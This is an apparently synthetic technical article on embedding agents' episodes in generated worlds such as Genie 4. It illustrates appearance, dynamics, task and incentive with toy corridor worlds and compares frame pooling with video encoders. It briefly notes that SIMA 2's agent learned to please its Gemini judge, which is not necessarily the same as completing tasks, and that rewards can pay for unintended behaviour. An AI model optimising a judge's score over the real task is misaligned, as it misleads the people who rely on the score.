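# Embedding agents' episodes in generated worlds, rather than single frames

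## Generated worlds, episodes and what their embeddings should preserve

A generated world is an interactive environment that a generative model produces from a description supplied by a user or a program. An agent is any system that chooses actions, usually a trained neural network. It acts in the world by pressing a key or issuing a command, and the surroundings change in response. AI developers train agents in these worlds because practice in the real world costs money, carries risks and can rarely be repeated under the same conditions, while hand-built simulators cover few situations. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give these reasons in their survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They also find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but much weaker ones for measuring how diverse a collection of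 environments is.

That gap matters once a generator can produce more worlds than anyone can look at. One response is to embed the worlds, assigning each a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar worlds get nearby vectors. A developer with a good embedding could find near-duplicates, notice what a training set lacks, or retrieve every world that resembles one in which an agent picked up a bad habit. The hard part is defining similarity, because two worlds can look alike but reward opposite behaviour, and an agent's training depends on the reward.

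### Worlds made of video and worlds written as code

Li and colleagues divide environments into neural ones, where a trained network predicts the next moment, and symbolic ones, where a program computes it from explicit rules.

Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026, is a neural network that generates video. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as real-time interactive simulation with its own sound. A user provides text or an image, moves through the resulting scene, and can type further instructions to change the weather or add a character. Subscribers to Google's top consumer plan got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie worlds don't run on a game engine. In an example from Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a ball rolls when the player bumps into it because the network has produced frames of a rolling ball. Genie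 4's predecessor, Genie 3, worked in the same general way, generating each frame in turn from the world's description and the user's actions, at 24 frames per second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*).

An ordinary game engine keeps a list of objects, positions and rules, so a locked door stays locked while the player is elsewhere. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) contrasts this with generated worlds and collects viewers' reports of lapses in the launch footage, including a castle tower that changes from square to round. Those reports are not a controlled test, and they don't establish what spatial representation the model has. However, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page also lists drifting objects as a limitation, along with a cap of about a minute of continuous interaction, or about 1,440 frames at Genie 3's frame rate. Comparing such worlds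 is difficult because nobody can open a file and read their rules. The rules exist only as regularities in what the network draws next, and they may change during a run.

Worlds written as code are easier to inspect. Among the examples in Li and colleagues' survey, Agent World Model builds environments from program code and databases, EnvScaler writes Python for worlds in which agents use software tools, and AutoEnv produces explicit code for both the transition rules and the rewards. A researcher can reset such a world, repeat an action, print the exact state, and read what the program rewards. Many code worlds return text or tool output rather than images, so a method that embeds frames applies only where the program also draws something.

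### Where the task comes from

Generated worlds don't come with tasks, and *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a way to add them. Its agent, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language model, practised in Genie 3 worlds. A separate Gemini model generates instructions that the agent could plausibly carry out from where it stands. The agent receives only frames and sends only keyboard and mouse inputs. Another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, without access to the game's internal variables. Its rubric covers whether the agent finished the task and whether it wasted actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers tuned the rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

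The agent practised on city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and the team then tested it on natural landscapes. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. Gemini's ratings were the training signal, so the agent learned to produce videos that Gemini rates highly, which is close to completing the tasks but not necessarily the same.

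Genie 3 has no part in this scoring. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that in an earlier trial with a SIMA agent, only the agent received the goal, and Genie 3 computed what came next from the agent's actions. The same candy store, with the same frames, can therefore be used for any number of tasks. If the instruction changes from "find the lollipop" to "find the exit", the score of the same video changes.

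Other systems also judge success separately. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap train an agent called Dreamer 4 inside a learned model of Minecraft, and a reward model identifies success in the imagined scenes. But the world and the goal are not always separate. In a robotics experiment with Genie 4, a Gemini model writes a plan for completing a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders, so information about the goal could shape the picture. In commercial games, the SIMA Team often detects success by reading on-screen text, such as a pop-up announcing an event, so the evidence of success is in the pixels.

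### An episode in words and symbols

Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, has standard terms for all this, which a very small world called BASE can illustrate. BASE is a forest corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 1 and has two buttons, left and right, each of which moves it one cell unless an end wall blocks it. Cell 5 contains a door, and entering that cell gives a reward of 1. Cell 4 contains a coin, which gives no reward. An episode, one run of the agent from start to end, lasts four button presses.

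The camera shows the whole corridor from the side. The agent is a plain round figure with no front or back, the coin stays on its string when the agent passes, and no score appears on screen.

| Term | Meaning | Symbol | In BASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the present moment that bears on what comes next | s | The agent's cell and the number of presses left |
| Observation | What the agent receives of the state | o | One frame |
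| Action | What the agent does | a | Left or right |
| Dynamics | How the state changes, given the current state and the action | P | One cell per press, unless a wall blocks it |
| Reward function | The rule that assigns a number to each transition | R | 1 for entering cell 5, otherwise 0 |
| Discount | How much less a reward counts for each step of delay | γ | 0.9, say |
| Return | The discounted sum of an episode's rewards | G | 0.729 for a walk straight to the door |
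| Policy | The rule by which the agent chooses actions | π | "Always press right" |
| Trajectory | The record of an episode, in order | τ | Five frames, four presses and, where available, four rewards |

In full, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. Li and colleagues let the reward depend on s and a only; including s′ is a common and slightly more general choice. A policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action in light of the history h, meaning what the agent has seen, done and earned so far. A trajectory is τ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …), and its return is

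G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. In BASE, the straight walk receives its single reward on the fourth press, so G = 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. Of the sixteen possible sequences of four presses with two buttons, only right-right-right-right earns the reward.

SIMA 2's score is given once, at the end of the video, and wasted actions at any point can lower it. It can therefore be written as R(s, a, s′) only if the state includes a record of what the agent has done so far.

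A trajectory depends on both the world and the policy, so an embedding of an episode reflects both. An agent in BASE that always presses left stands against the wall for five identical frames and earns nothing, so its episode contains no evidence about the door's reward. Describing the world itself requires many episodes, or running the same agents in every world.

### Four senses of sameness, and four more worlds

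Two worlds have the same appearance if corresponding states look alike. They have the same dynamics if the same action in corresponding states has the same consequences, whatever the states look like. They set the same task if their reward functions specify the same goal, even if the reward values differ. They share an incentive if the same behaviour earns high reward in both. Incentives depend on both rewards and dynamics, and they include high-reward behaviour that the designer never intended.

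Each of four variants of BASE changes one thing and keeps as much as possible of the rest.

REDRAWN keeps every rule but draws the corridor as an ice cave. REVERSED keeps the forest and the movement rules, but the agent starts in cell 5, at the door, and gets the reward for entering cell 1. A successful walk in REVERSED shows the same frames as a successful walk in BASE, in the opposite order. In CARRIED, the floor moves the agent one cell to the right at every press, whichever button it chooses, and the agent gets the same reward as before for reaching the door. In COIN, the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the coin's cell and nothing for reaching the door.

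| Compared with BASE | Appearance | Dynamics | Task | Incentive | Paying sequences, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDRAWN | Different | Same | Same | Same | 1 |
| REVERSED | Same frames, opposite order | Same | Different | Different | 1 |
| CARRIED | Same | Different | Same | Different | 16 |
| COIN | Same | Same | Different | Overlapping | 3 |

Comparing BASE with REDRAWN tests appearance. An embedding meant to capture any of the other three senses should place the two together despite the ice. Comparing BASE with REVERSED tests task, and single frames are useless here because a frame of the agent in cell 3 could come from either world. Only the order of the frames shows which way the agent is going.

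CARRIED differs from BASE in its dynamics. The agent's frames match those of a straight walk in BASE one for one, and the reward function is identical. But a wrong press in BASE loses the agent its reward, while no press in CARRIED can, so an agent trained in CARRIED has no reason to prefer either button. The incentive therefore differs even though the task, in the sense of the reward rule, is the same.

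COIN differs from BASE only in its task. A walk straight to the door passes the coin, so it earns reward in both worlds, and a recording without rewards is the same in both, including the button presses. The incentives overlap asymmetrically. An agent that has mastered BASE presses right four times, which also earns the full reward in COIN. An agent that has mastered COIN needs only the first three of those presses, and if it then presses left, it still earns the full reward in COIN but would earn nothing in BASE.

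Worlds like COIN are plausible. One of Google DeepMind's demonstration prompts for Genie 4 describes a ski run with "collectible coin-like targets ahead". The prompt specifies how the targets look, but whether an agent should collect, avoid or ignore them would depend on a reward that somebody adds afterwards.

### Distance and clusters on a two-dimensional map

Suppose a researcher embeds the five worlds by hand with two numbers each. One is greenness, the share of green in the picture: 0.8 for the forest and 0.1 for the ice cave. The other is the position of the paying cell, divided by five. BASE and CARRIED both land at (0.8, 1.0), REDRAWN at (0.1, 1.0), REVERSED at (0.8, 0.2) and COIN at (0.8, 0.8). The ordinary straight-line distance between two points is

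d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²),

which puts BASE at distance 0.7 from REDRAWN, 0.8 from REVERSED, 0.2 from COIN and 0 from CARRIED.

Clustering sorts points into groups whose members lie close together. A simple rule, joining any two points less than 0.5 apart, groups BASE, CARRIED and COIN together and leaves REDRAWN and REVERSED each alone. If the researcher decides that colour matters little and divides greenness by ten, REDRAWN moves to within 0.07 of BASE and joins the large group, even though the worlds themselves have not changed.

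CARRIED and BASE have the same position in the embedding under either weighting, because neither number measures what the buttons do. No clustering algorithm can separate two worlds that the embedding has merged. The grouping also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 would remove COIN from the group, though 0.5 is not right or wrong in itself.

Embeddings from neural networks typically have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled coordinates, so a researcher cannot read off which ones respond to the scenery and which to the task. The researcher can, however, check where the embedding places pairs with known differences. The correct placement depends on which kind of similarity the embedding is meant to capture. An embedding of dynamics should separate only CARRIED from the other four worlds. An embedding of tasks should put BASE, REDRAWN and CARRIED together, with REVERSED and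 COIN each in a separate place. An embedding of incentives should put only REDRAWN at the same point as BASE, with COIN nearby.

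## Averaging image embeddings over an episode's frames

The easiest way to embed an episode is to run some of its frames separately through an existing image-embedding model and combine the resulting vectors into one. This method needs no further training and no access to the world's rules.

### From frames to one vector

Most of the 1,440 frames in a one-minute episode look almost exactly like their neighbours, so researchers keep a few at even intervals. Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) keep 16 in *Clipstral*, the paper that introduces Mistral's embedding model of the same name.

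Each frame then goes through an image model, usually one of three types. CLIP is trained on captioned pictures to move each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. SigLIP uses the same kind of data, but its training classifies each picture-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. DINO-type models are trained on pictures alone, with one copy of a network learning to reproduce another copy's output for a different view of the same picture.

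The last step, pooling, combines the frame vectors x₁, …, x_T into one vector. Mean pooling computes (x₁ + … + x_T)/T. Max pooling takes the highest value of each coordinate across all frames. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, using a small trained network to compute the weights from the frames' contents.

Tomasini and colleagues compared the three by training a version of the same image model for each, on captioned video and with equal computation. They measured retrieval (how often the correct clip or caption ranked first) and classification (how often the nearest class name was correct). They pooled over patches, the small squares the model divides each frame into, rather than over one vector per frame.

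| Version | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Image model before video training | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| Attention pooling | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Mean pooling | 56.8 | 58.7 |
| Maximum pooling | 59.4 | 59.0 |
| Spatio-temporal encoder on frame vectors, then maximum | 60.7 | 59.2 |
| Spatio-temporal encoder on patches, then maximum | 62.9 | 59.9 |

Maximum pooling performed best. Tomasini and colleagues suggest this may be because the image model had used maximum pooling in its earlier training, so the ranking may be different for other image models.

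The spatio-temporal encoder is a four-layer network in which every patch of every frame can exchange information with every other patch before pooling. It added 3.5 points to retrieval and 0.9 to classification. These gains are modest for the only component that gives the model access to the order of the frames, and the benchmarks are part of the reason.

### What pooling discards

In BASE, the five-cell corridor with a door at the right end, each frame can be embedded as a single number, the agent's cell divided by five. A successful walk then produces 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0. A successful walk in REVERSED, where the reward is at the left end, produces the same numbers in reverse order. Both walks have a mean of 0.6 and a maximum of 1.0.

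The two worlds reward opposite behaviour, but their successful episodes have exactly the same embedding because averaging ignores the order of the frames. A better image model would not fix this. Taking the largest value also ignores order, as does attention if its weights depend only on what the frames contain.

Pooling also dilutes short events. Suppose that picking up a coin is visible for one second of a one-minute episode, or 24 frames of 1,440. If a is the average embedding of the ordinary frames and b the average embedding of the event frames, the episode's mean is

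m = (1416a + 24b)/1440 = a + (b − a)/60.

The event moves the mean by at most a sixtieth of the distance between event frames and ordinary ones, and by less if the event frames differ and partly cancel out. Redrawing the forest as an ice cave changes every frame, so it moves the mean by the full distance between forest and ice cave frames. Even a slight change in lighting that lasts the whole minute can move the mean more than the coin does, although the coin may be the only thing that earns a reward.

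Sampling frames makes a brief event's weight more erratic. With 16 evenly spaced frames, one every 3.75 seconds, a one-second event has about a 27% chance of appearing in the sample. It gets a sixteenth of the weight if it appears and none if it doesn't.

With the maximum, a single frame can set a coordinate if its value there exceeds that of every other frame, so a brief flash or a one-frame rendering glitch can count as much as a backdrop that lasts a minute. The maximum also does not reflect duration, so an agent that dawdles in cell 1 and one that walks straight to the door get the same result if both visit the same cells.

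The same arithmetic applies to agents that work in text, if a researcher averages an embedding of each step.

### Why pooled frames score well on video benchmarks

Despite these losses, mean pooling is hard to beat on many standard tests. In *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) attribute this partly to the similarity between a clip's frames. They subtracted the dataset's average from the frame embeddings, then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and, after this subtraction, about 0 for unrelated frames. Frames from the same clip averaged 0.64 in MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, and 0.71 in Something-Something v2, which shows people handling everyday objects. The mean therefore holds most of what the frames contain, and any change over time is a small deviation from it.

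How much the deviation matters depends on the question. Oyama and colleagues compared the mean with a temporal transformer, a network that receives all the frame vectors and their positions. On MSR-VTT, where captions mostly describe what is visible, the correct clip ranked first for 43.4% of queries with the mean and 44.2% with the transformer. On a version of Something-Something v2 whose queries describe only the action, such as pushing something from left to right, it ranked first for 51.9% with the mean and 78.5% with the transformer. That test has only 174 queries, but the gap is far larger than the variation between training runs.

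X-Pool, which weights frames by their relevance to the query, reached 55.9% and did not close the gap. No single frame shows a push to the right, so no weighting of separate frames can recover it.

In *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025) measured how often a video's correct label can be identified from its still content alone. They took eight frames per video and had one model describe each frame. A language model then reduced the descriptions to a list of visible objects, leaving out any actions. Finally, they tested whether a text-embedding model could match the list to the correct label.

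On UCF101, a set of action videos, the object lists alone gave 63.3% accuracy, against 66.3% for descriptions that also included the activities. On Kinetics-400, another action set, they gave 45.9%, against 48.0%. Objects can be good evidence of an activity, as a piano is of piano playing. Training a simple classifier on each dataset raised the accuracy from objects to 80.3% on UCF101 and 60.7% on Kinetics-400, but the classifier could also use accidental regularities, such as the flowers that often appear in make-up videos.

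They also tried different ways of using the full descriptions in the comparison. On Kinetics-400, the middle frame alone gave 39.7%, an average over frames 46.6%, and the frames in sequence 48.0%. On UCF101, the average did slightly better than the sequence. Using more frames helped, but keeping them in order added little or nothing.

These measurements depend on the models that wrote and matched the descriptions. In a check on 100 frames, people confirmed 87.6% of the listed objects. On Something-Something v2, the variants not trained on the dataset all scored below 8%, and the best trained classifier reached only 16.0%, so the method's results there are weak evidence of what the videos require.

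To build fairer tests, Shvetsova and colleagues removed every video that nine versions of their object-only method all classified correctly. This removed 73% of the UCF101 test set and 55% of Kinetics-400, but only 7% of Something-Something v2. One video model's accuracy on Kinetics-400 fell from 85.0% to 71.9% on the remaining videos. Removing any set of easy examples would cause some of that drop, so it doesn't directly measure how much the model relied on objects.

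Many questions in newer video benchmarks can still be answered from a single frame. *VideoKR* (2026) reports that frontier models could answer more than 35% of the questions in two knowledge-heavy benchmarks, MMVU and VideoMMMU, from one random frame. In *Video-Index* (2026), accuracy on the MMWorld benchmark was 67% with one frame and 68% with 32.

The *Clipstral* results show that a single benchmark can be misleading. Tomasini and colleagues averaged the frame embeddings of MetaCLIP 2, an image model, and it scored 71.8% on Kinetics-400, ahead of two models built for video. On Something-Something v2, the same version of MetaCLIP 2 scored 6.2%, while Clipstral scored 24.9%.

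A developer choosing an embedding for generated worlds should therefore give little weight to a high score on Kinetics-400. Its labels are associated with particular objects, but an agent can do many different tasks in the same generated candy store.

### Cheap repairs

Several small changes restore some information about time without a full video encoder. The table shows what each change restores in the corridor. It includes the two successful walks, an agent in BASE that goes two cells right and comes back, and one that stands in cell 1 throughout.

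| Summary of the frames | BASE walk | REVERSED walk | There and back | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average frame difference | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| First and last frame | 0.2, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Time-weighted mean | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

**Frame differences.** Subtracting each frame's vector from the next one's removes the constant backdrop and leaves the changes. But if a researcher then averages the differences, everything between the ends cancels:

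((x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (x_T − x_{T−1}))/(T − 1) = (x_T − x₁)/(T − 1).

The average difference separates BASE from REVERSED, but it can't distinguish a round trip from standing still, because the differences in a round trip cancel out. Weighting each difference by its time step before adding them prevents this.

In *RESUME*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested these summaries on features from two frozen image encoders. They played 200 clips forwards and backwards and checked whether the top-ranked answer to a question about order changed. The answer never changed with the mean plus the two end frames in no particular order, because reversing a clip leaves that summary the same. It changed for 68–71% of clips with untimed statistics of the differences, and for 75–86% with time-weighted differences. A changed answer shows that the summary is sensitive to order, but not that either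 answer was correct.

The summaries built from differences lost information about the scenery. On questions about static content, they scored between 0.195 and 0.290, close to the 0.200 of a random summary, while the mean with end frames scored 0.685. Differences are therefore better as an addition to the mean than as a replacement for it.

Storing the vectors of the first and last frames separately, in order, records the net change and some of the scenery. *Chirality in Action* (Bagad and Zisserman, 2025) tested such summaries on pairs of opposite actions, like folding and unfolding, by training a linear classifier on DINOv2 features. A single frame from either end did fairly well, since a folded cloth suggests that someone has just folded it. Using more frames in order did better, with little gain beyond 16. Averaging the frame vectors did clearly worse than joining them end to end or weighting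 them by time.

Joining 16 vectors of 384 numbers gives 6,144 numbers per clip. Bagad and Zisserman instead train a small network that compresses the sequence into a static vector z_s and a change vector z_d, which together take 768 numbers. In the network's internal space, the clip is at z_s + (t/T)z_d at time t, so it moves in a straight line from start to end.

A position code is a set of numbers that identifies a frame's place in the episode. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues added codes made of sines and cosines of the time step to frozen image features for robot control in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (2025). A gripper moving down to a cube looks almost the same as one moving up, but the next action is different. Across 14 image models and ten simulated tasks, the robots succeeded about 56% of the time without any time signal, 58% with recent frames and their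 differences, and 63% with position codes. Tsagkas and colleagues argue that the differences helped less because consecutive frames are so similar that subtracting them leaves almost nothing.

In that experiment the robot's controller received each coded frame separately. Attaching a code to each frame and then averaging doesn't improve an embedding of a whole episode, because the result is the ordinary mean plus the mean of the codes, which is the same for every episode of the same length. The code must interact with the frame's content before averaging, either through a trained network or by multiplication, as in the table's time-weighted mean. Clock time can also mislead when agents work at different speeds or a task has several phases. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest restarting the count after each subtask.

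Oyama and colleagues' fix needs more training. It subtracts the mean embedding from each frame's embedding, runs only the deviations through a temporal transformer, and adds the result back to the mean. The clip is still represented by a single vector, and the first result is correct for 81.6% of the action queries, up from 51.9% with the plain mean.

*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) describes an easy way to check whether such a repair uses order: play the test clips backwards and leave the text queries unchanged. A model that ignores order will score the same. When Oyama and colleagues did this, their method's score on the action queries fell from 81.8% to 38.3%. But success on one dataset doesn't guarantee that an embedding will separate forwards from backwards on another. On RTime, a test in which every clip competes with its own reversed copy, the method ranked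 the correct clip first for 35.5% of captions, hardly better than the plain mean's 34.8%.

None of these repairs can distinguish a straight walk in BASE from the same walk in CARRIED, where the floor moves the agent, or in COIN, where the reward is for the coin, because the frames are identical and in the same order.

### Checking scenery and finding look-alikes

Mean pooling works well for checking whether a training set has enough caves, kitchens and night scenes, because the order of the frames is irrelevant and a one-second event should have little influence. It places BASE far from REDRAWN, its ice-cave twin, which is correct for a map of scenery but not for a map of tasks. It also helps developers find worlds that look nearly the same, so they can compare the rules and rewards more closely.

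The method is also fast at scale. In a test by Oyama and colleagues, searching 100,000 clips took 0.004 milliseconds per query with one vector per clip, but about 4 milliseconds or more with two methods that compare the query with individual frames.

The mean works best when an episode stays in one place. If an agent spends half its time in a forest and half in an ice cave, the average falls between the two and may resemble neither, so splitting the episode where the scene changes and storing a vector for each part works better. The mean also reflects only what the agent sees. If an agent never leaves the first room, the embedding represents only that room, so a survey of scenery needs agents that explore.

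## Video encoders and how much motion they record

A video encoder processes a whole clip and combines information across its frames, whereas frame pooling embeds each frame separately. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes one such encoder from Meta. It cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and gives each block a vector. Attention then updates each block's vector using all the other blocks, including those from other moments in the clip.

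The output is still one vector per block, and researchers often average these vectors to get one per clip. The average can reflect order, because the vector for the agent's current location can depend on where the agent stood a moment earlier. A video encoder can therefore separate a successful walk in BASE from one in REVERSED, which shows the same frames in the opposite order. The distance between the two clips' vectors depends on how the encoder was trained.

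### Three training objectives

V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting hidden parts of a clip. The encoder E receives a clip x with some blocks missing. A second network, the predictor P, receives the encoder's output together with markers Δ for the missing positions, and it predicts the embeddings of the missing blocks. The correct answers come from a copy of the encoder, Ē, which receives the complete clip y. Training minimises

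‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences, counted over the hidden blocks only. The copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's own, and training never adjusts them directly. Without that precaution, the networks could reach a perfect score by giving every clip the same embedding.

Because V-JEPA 2 predicts embeddings, its encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, and the model can still predict where a moving object will go. Assran and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of video. Its 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, also predicts embeddings.

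VideoMAE hides blocks too, but it is trained to reproduce their pixels. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Parast and colleagues, 2026) argues that this forces the encoder to use capacity on texture, lighting and background, since every wrong pixel counts as an error. ViCLIP learns to match clips with their captions, much as CLIP does with pictures. VideoPrism, from Google, combines matching with masked prediction. Captions rarely mention how fast something moves, so matching alone does little to train an encoder to record speed.

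Attention between frames doesn't guarantee that a network relies on motion. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) tested TimeSformer, which has such attention and is trained on action labels, on 32 kinds of action that people find hard to recognise when the frames are out of order. After they removed the people from the clips and filled the gaps with background, the network kept 77.0% of its original accuracy. One version of their method for reducing this reliance on background cut this proportion to 66.5%, but accuracy on the ordinary clips fell from 80.9% to 73.9%. An encoder that relies on background in the same way could sort generated worlds by location but record little of what the agent does there.

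### Splitting an embedding into content and change

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, developed a way to measure how an encoder represents change over time. They take a clip and a transformed copy, for example the same clip played backwards. If z is the clip's embedding and z′ is the copy's, with its block vectors moved back to the original positions, then

content c = (z + z′)/2 and change d = (z − z′)/2.

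For example, suppose the embedding of a walk in the corridor consists of its mean position and average frame difference. A successful BASE walk then has the embedding (0.6, 0.2), and a successful REVERSED walk has (0.6, −0.2). Their content is (0.6, 0), and the change is (0, 0.2).

Kim and colleagues prove that reversing a clip produces no change component in an encoder that processes each frame separately. Such an encoder turns frames x₁, …, x_N into f(x₁), …, f(x_N). Reversing the clip produces the same vectors in the opposite order, so d is exactly zero once they are put back in their original order. Another network could still recover the direction of time by comparing vectors at different positions, but it can't be recovered from the vectors' average.

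Kim and colleagues also argue that if a caption is just as likely to accompany a clip as its mirror image, matching clips to captions does not train an encoder to tell the two apart. Their proof covers a simplified training loss and not the normalised embeddings that models like SigLIP use, so they rely on measurement for those models.

Their measure of consistency is

κ = ‖E[y d]‖² / E‖d‖²,

where E is the average over clips and y is +1 or −1, depending on the direction of the change. If every clip's embedding moves by the same vector, κ is 1. If the movements point in unrelated directions, they cancel out, and κ was about 0.001 for random directions in this test. A high κ means that "faster" is the same direction in the embedding whether the clip shows a kitchen or a forest, so a researcher can find that direction in a few examples and apply it to new scenes.

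The table shows results for 1,200 clips of people handling objects. The last two columns show how accurately a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings, distinguishes forward from backward playback and normal from half speed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Encoder | Training | κ, reversal | κ, speed | κ, mirroring | Probe, time direction | Probe, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
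| SigLIP | Captions, single frames | No change component | 0.0016 | 0.0014 | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| ViCLIP | Captions, whole clips | 0.0012 | 0.042 | 0.0019 | 56.9% | 70.3% |
| VideoMAE | Hidden pixels | 0.0032 | 0.632 | 0.045 | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, smaller | Hidden embeddings | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.031 | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, larger | Hidden embeddings | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.074 | 79.7% | 84.7% |

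ViCLIP has attention across frames, but its κ for reversal is about the same as for random directions. VideoMAE has by far the most consistent direction for speed, but almost no consistent direction for reversal. Only the V-JEPA encoders have a shared direction for all three changes.

Even for the smaller V-JEPA encoder, reversing a clip changes its embedding much less than replacing it with an unrelated clip does. The embeddings of a clip and its reversed copy differ by 2d, and the average of ‖d‖² is 0.064 times the variance of the embeddings across clips. Their average squared distance is therefore 4 × 0.064 = 0.256 times the variance, compared with twice the variance for two unrelated clips. The ratio is 0.128, so the root-mean-square distance between a clip and its reversed copy is about 0.36 times that between unrelated clips.

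The distance between a clip and its reversed copy is therefore only about a third of the distance between unrelated clips, or just under half with the larger encoder. If those proportions hold for generated worlds, V-JEPA would separate BASE from REVERSED, but clustering a varied collection would probably still put them in the same group.

### A speed test, from the encoder to the answer

Information can also disappear after the encoder. Kim and colleagues traced speed information through a video-language model in which a connecting network passes the output of a frozen V-JEPA encoder to a language model. Each of their 540 test videos shows one clip twice, with one copy above the other. The question is whether one copy moves faster than, slower than or at the same speed as the other, so guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

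A linear probe on the frozen V-JEPA features was right 86.7% of the time, and a probe on the connecting network's output was right 83.5% of the time. Inside the language model, at the position where it produces its answer, probe accuracy fell to about 47–54%. The model itself answered correctly 33.7% of the time, which is chance. It gave the same answer for a clip and a version with different timing in 89% of cases.

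The model had learned from captions and questions that rarely depend on speed. Kim and colleagues then added questions about clips they had altered, with the alteration determining each answer. These questions made up about 6% of the training examples, and accuracy rose to 92.8%. With SigLIP as the encoder, the same addition gave 34.8% at that stage of training. When taught only to tell forward from backward play, the V-JEPA model did so with 95.9% accuracy, but its answers about speed stayed near chance.

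A researcher mapping worlds should take vectors from the encoder itself, because the later layers of a video-language model, or the model's written descriptions, may have lost information about motion.

### Reversed, static and damaged clips

A linear probe learns from labels which directions of an embedding to use, while an ordinary distance adds up all of them. Alrasheed and colleagues report results for both in a comparison of four frozen encoders, each with about 300 million parameters. One test used 17 pairs of opposite kitchen actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With V-JEPA 2, a linear probe chose the right action 66.0% of the time, and a rule based on the nearest clips did so 60.0% of the time. With VideoMAEv2, the figures were 56.8% and 47.7%. The nearest-clip result is closer to what a map without labels would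 provide.

Their other tests used Something-Something v2. For each encoder, they trained the same kind of small classifier to name the action.

| Encoder | Accuracy, ordinary clips | Similarity of a clip to its reversal | Planning success, clear images | Planning success, degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 71.8% | 0.578 | 98.3% | 46.1% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 70.1% | 0.408 | 96.7% | 22.2% |
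| VideoMAEv2 | 51.8% | 0.624 | 35.0% | 0.6% |
| VideoPrism | 29.9% | 0.848 | 31.7% | 6.7% |

The similarities are cosines, so a lower number means that reversal changes the embedding more. That change could be noise, so Alrasheed and colleagues also measured what fraction of the changed answers were the opposite action, such as pulling instead of pushing. They multiplied that fraction by one minus the cosine to get a score. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism.

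They also replaced every frame of a clip with a single still. The average similarity between the embeddings of the still version and the real clip was 0.343 for V-JEPA 2, 0.603 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.863 for VideoPrism. V-JEPA 2.1 is newer than V-JEPA 2 and more accurate at action recognition, but its embeddings change less when a clip is reversed or frozen, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better record of motion.

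The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the V-JEPA results. The first V-JEPA model learned from about 2 million clips, compared with 22 million for V-JEPA 2, and its similarity under reversal was almost the same, at 0.391. The four encoders also differ in resolution, clip length and type of training data, so Alrasheed and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to the training objective.

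Their strangest result came from blanking out a random half of the small blocks in each clip. VideoPrism's embeddings of the damaged clips kept a similarity above 0.98 to those of the intact clips, but its classification accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings changed more, yet its accuracy was still 46.1%. VideoPrism's accuracy was already low on the intact clips, but on a second dataset it also fell, from 34.1% to 4.2%, while the similarity stayed at 0.976.

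A two-number example shows how this can happen. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, even though their second numbers have opposite signs. If every clip has a first number near 10, only the second number distinguishes the clips, and it hardly affects the cosine. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Alrasheed and colleagues offer a related explanation, that similar clips become tightly packed together when clips are matched to text.

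A researcher therefore needs to know how similar unrelated worlds are under the same encoder before concluding that two generated worlds with a similarity of 0.98 are duplicates.

The planning experiment tested whether these differences matter to an agent. Alrasheed and colleagues attached an identical small network to each frozen encoder and trained it to predict how the features change when a simulated robot arm makes a given movement. A planner tried 100 sequences of five movements, kept the best ten, generated new sequences near those, and repeated this before acting. The tasks were opening a drawer and closing a door.

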